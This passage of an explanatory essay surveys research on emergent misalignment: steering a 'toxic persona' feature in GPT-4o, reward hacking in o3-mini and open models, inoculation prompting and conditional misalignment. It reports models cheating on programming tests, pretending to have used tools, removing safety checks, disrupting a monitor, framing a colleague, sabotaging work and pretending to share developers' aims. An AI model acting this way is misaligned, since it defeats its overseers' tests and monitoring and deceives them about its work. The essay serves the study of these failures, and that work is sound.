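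In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version without safety training. Each run covered one domain (code, health, law or car maintenance), and a grading model rewarded either accurate or inaccurate responses.

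The researchers then asked the models 44 questions on other matters, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Rewarding inaccurate responses led to substantial misalignment in many of the domains, and more in the helpful-only models. Safety training made no such difference in the team's SFT experiments with GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses.

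An SFT example contains hundreds of tokens that could carry traces of a malicious character, while a reward is a single number. Rewards can still produce broad misalignment, so Wang and colleagues infer that it is "easy to specify", probably because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation in GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on the 44 questions before and after SFT on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and chose the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and they call it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

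Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the strength of the steering so that at most 10% of responses became incoherent. The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared on the test.

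The steering experiments all used GPT-4o, so they don't directly show what changed in o3-mini. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from o3-mini's written reasoning, which mentioned personas such as a "bad boy" more often after training that rewarded inaccurate advice than after training that rewarded accurate advice. This evidence fits the same explanation but doesn't test it by intervening on the model.

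Features found by comparing models before and after training could be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares their effects with those of matched random directions. The results support the view that narrow training strengthens a character the model could already play.

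The change in GPT-4o was also easy to undo. After 35 small updates on secure code, only one ambiguous response to the test questions still counted as misaligned. After the same number of updates on good health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, 0.5% of responses were still misaligned.

### When a model learns to cheat

Developers don't normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they may accidentally reward cheating. In programming tasks, a model can sometimes earn the reward without solving the problem by exploiting a flaw in the automatic tests, which is called reward hacking.

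Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. But compared with a copy trained under a stricter grader, it more often pretended to have used tools it didn't have and removed safety checks when they conflicted with its task. Learning to cheat affected other behavior much less broadly than training on bad advice did.

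Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a wider spread in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned about shortcuts either from the prompt or from synthetic documents added to earlier training, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using those shortcuts. In six tests of misconduct outside the coding tasks, the models that had learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

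In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and a set of programming problems with three known flaws. The table gives rates of misaligned behaviour for some of the models that learned to cheat. It includes three of the six tests covered by the average.

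| Model and source of information about the shortcuts | Average | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
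| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Cheating was easy to produce, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. A single test accounts for more than four-fifths of the highest model average in the table. Some of the misconduct may also come from the synthetic documents rather than the reward, since the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers supplied the shortcuts through both documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned than before.

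Golechha and colleagues can't tell which difference from Anthropic's set-up matters, because Anthropic hasn't published its models or training tasks. Their results do show that cheating doesn't reliably make a model broadly misaligned.

What a model learns before reinforcement learning can also determine whether it cheats at all. *Countdown-Code* reports that cheating in 1% of the SFT examples was enough to teach the model to cheat. The habit came back during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

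### Telling the model that the shortcut is acceptable

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could reduce the spread by telling the model, in the prompt used during reinforcement learning, that the shortcut was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved much better on the unrelated tests. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The usual explanation is that permission to cheat changes what cheating implies about the model. Suppose a faulty checker accepts any answer with the correct last digit, so that 78 earns full reward for "23 + 45 =". Writing 78 is deceptive when the model has been asked for the correct sum. But a well-behaved assistant could write 78 if told that only the last digit matters, because it would be following instructions.

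Permission may also leave less for training to change. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it. To reach 99%, training has to raise the log odds of cheating by 6.8 in the first case and by 2.4 in the second. If part of that increase comes from strengthening a bad persona, permission would reduce that strengthening by almost two-thirds. These numbers are illustrative, but Golechha's team did find that models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt asked them to.

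The same team could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. Misalignment on the two most sensitive tests was highest with the prompts meant to prevent it. Each instruction had only one run and misalignment rates were low overall, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that the benefit isn't guaranteed.

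In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that inoculation may make the bad behaviour depend on cues in the prompt instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 by SFT to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt saying that it does this but is otherwise truthful and helpful. They asked the model unrelated questions with and without that prompt. With the prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training responses, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own.

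After a model was trained on another model's responses, prompts similar in form to the training prompt could also bring out misaligned answers, even when they included an instruction to give correct answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses, only the exact training prompt did.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to it. But self-written responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably and Qwen3-32B hardly at all. Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know how much conditional misalignment it leaves after inoculation.

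Mixing in good data had a similar effect. When 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for answers written as code. The model had learned to behave differently in different contexts, like the models in the experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues that answered under label A and refused under label B, so a test without the relevant cue will not detect the misalignment.

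### Why a persona is easier to move than addition

These experiments show that a narrow reward can shift a broad trait, and that the training prompt can affect which trait shifts and when it appears. This does not mean that a trainer could strengthen addition just as easily by rewarding a few sums.

A persona can help in the same way on every training prompt. If a grader rewards bad advice, one direction in the activations that makes the model more careless or malicious will raise the reward for questions about brakes, tyres and oil alike. This direction is shared across prompts, like the number b in the toy adder. It also acts on every other prompt, which is why the effect spreads so far.

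A fixed direction can't do the same for addition, because the answer changes from sum to sum. A reward for correct sums may strengthen formatting or stored answers rather than the ability to add. Similarly, a model rewarded for bad advice could learn to give it only about cars, without adopting the persona. In these experiments, models often learned the broad trait, but the trainers hadn't selected it. They rewarded bad advice and identified the persona afterwards.

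Researchers could adapt inoculation prompting to arithmetic by training two copies of a model on the same sums with the same reward, telling one to work out each answer and the other to recall it. They would then test both copies with a neutral prompt on longer numbers and on training sums with one digit changed. If the first copy did better, the wording of the training prompt would have influenced whether the reward strengthened calculation or recall. They would also have to repeat the test with each training prompt, in case the difference appeared only when the prompt contained the matching instruction.
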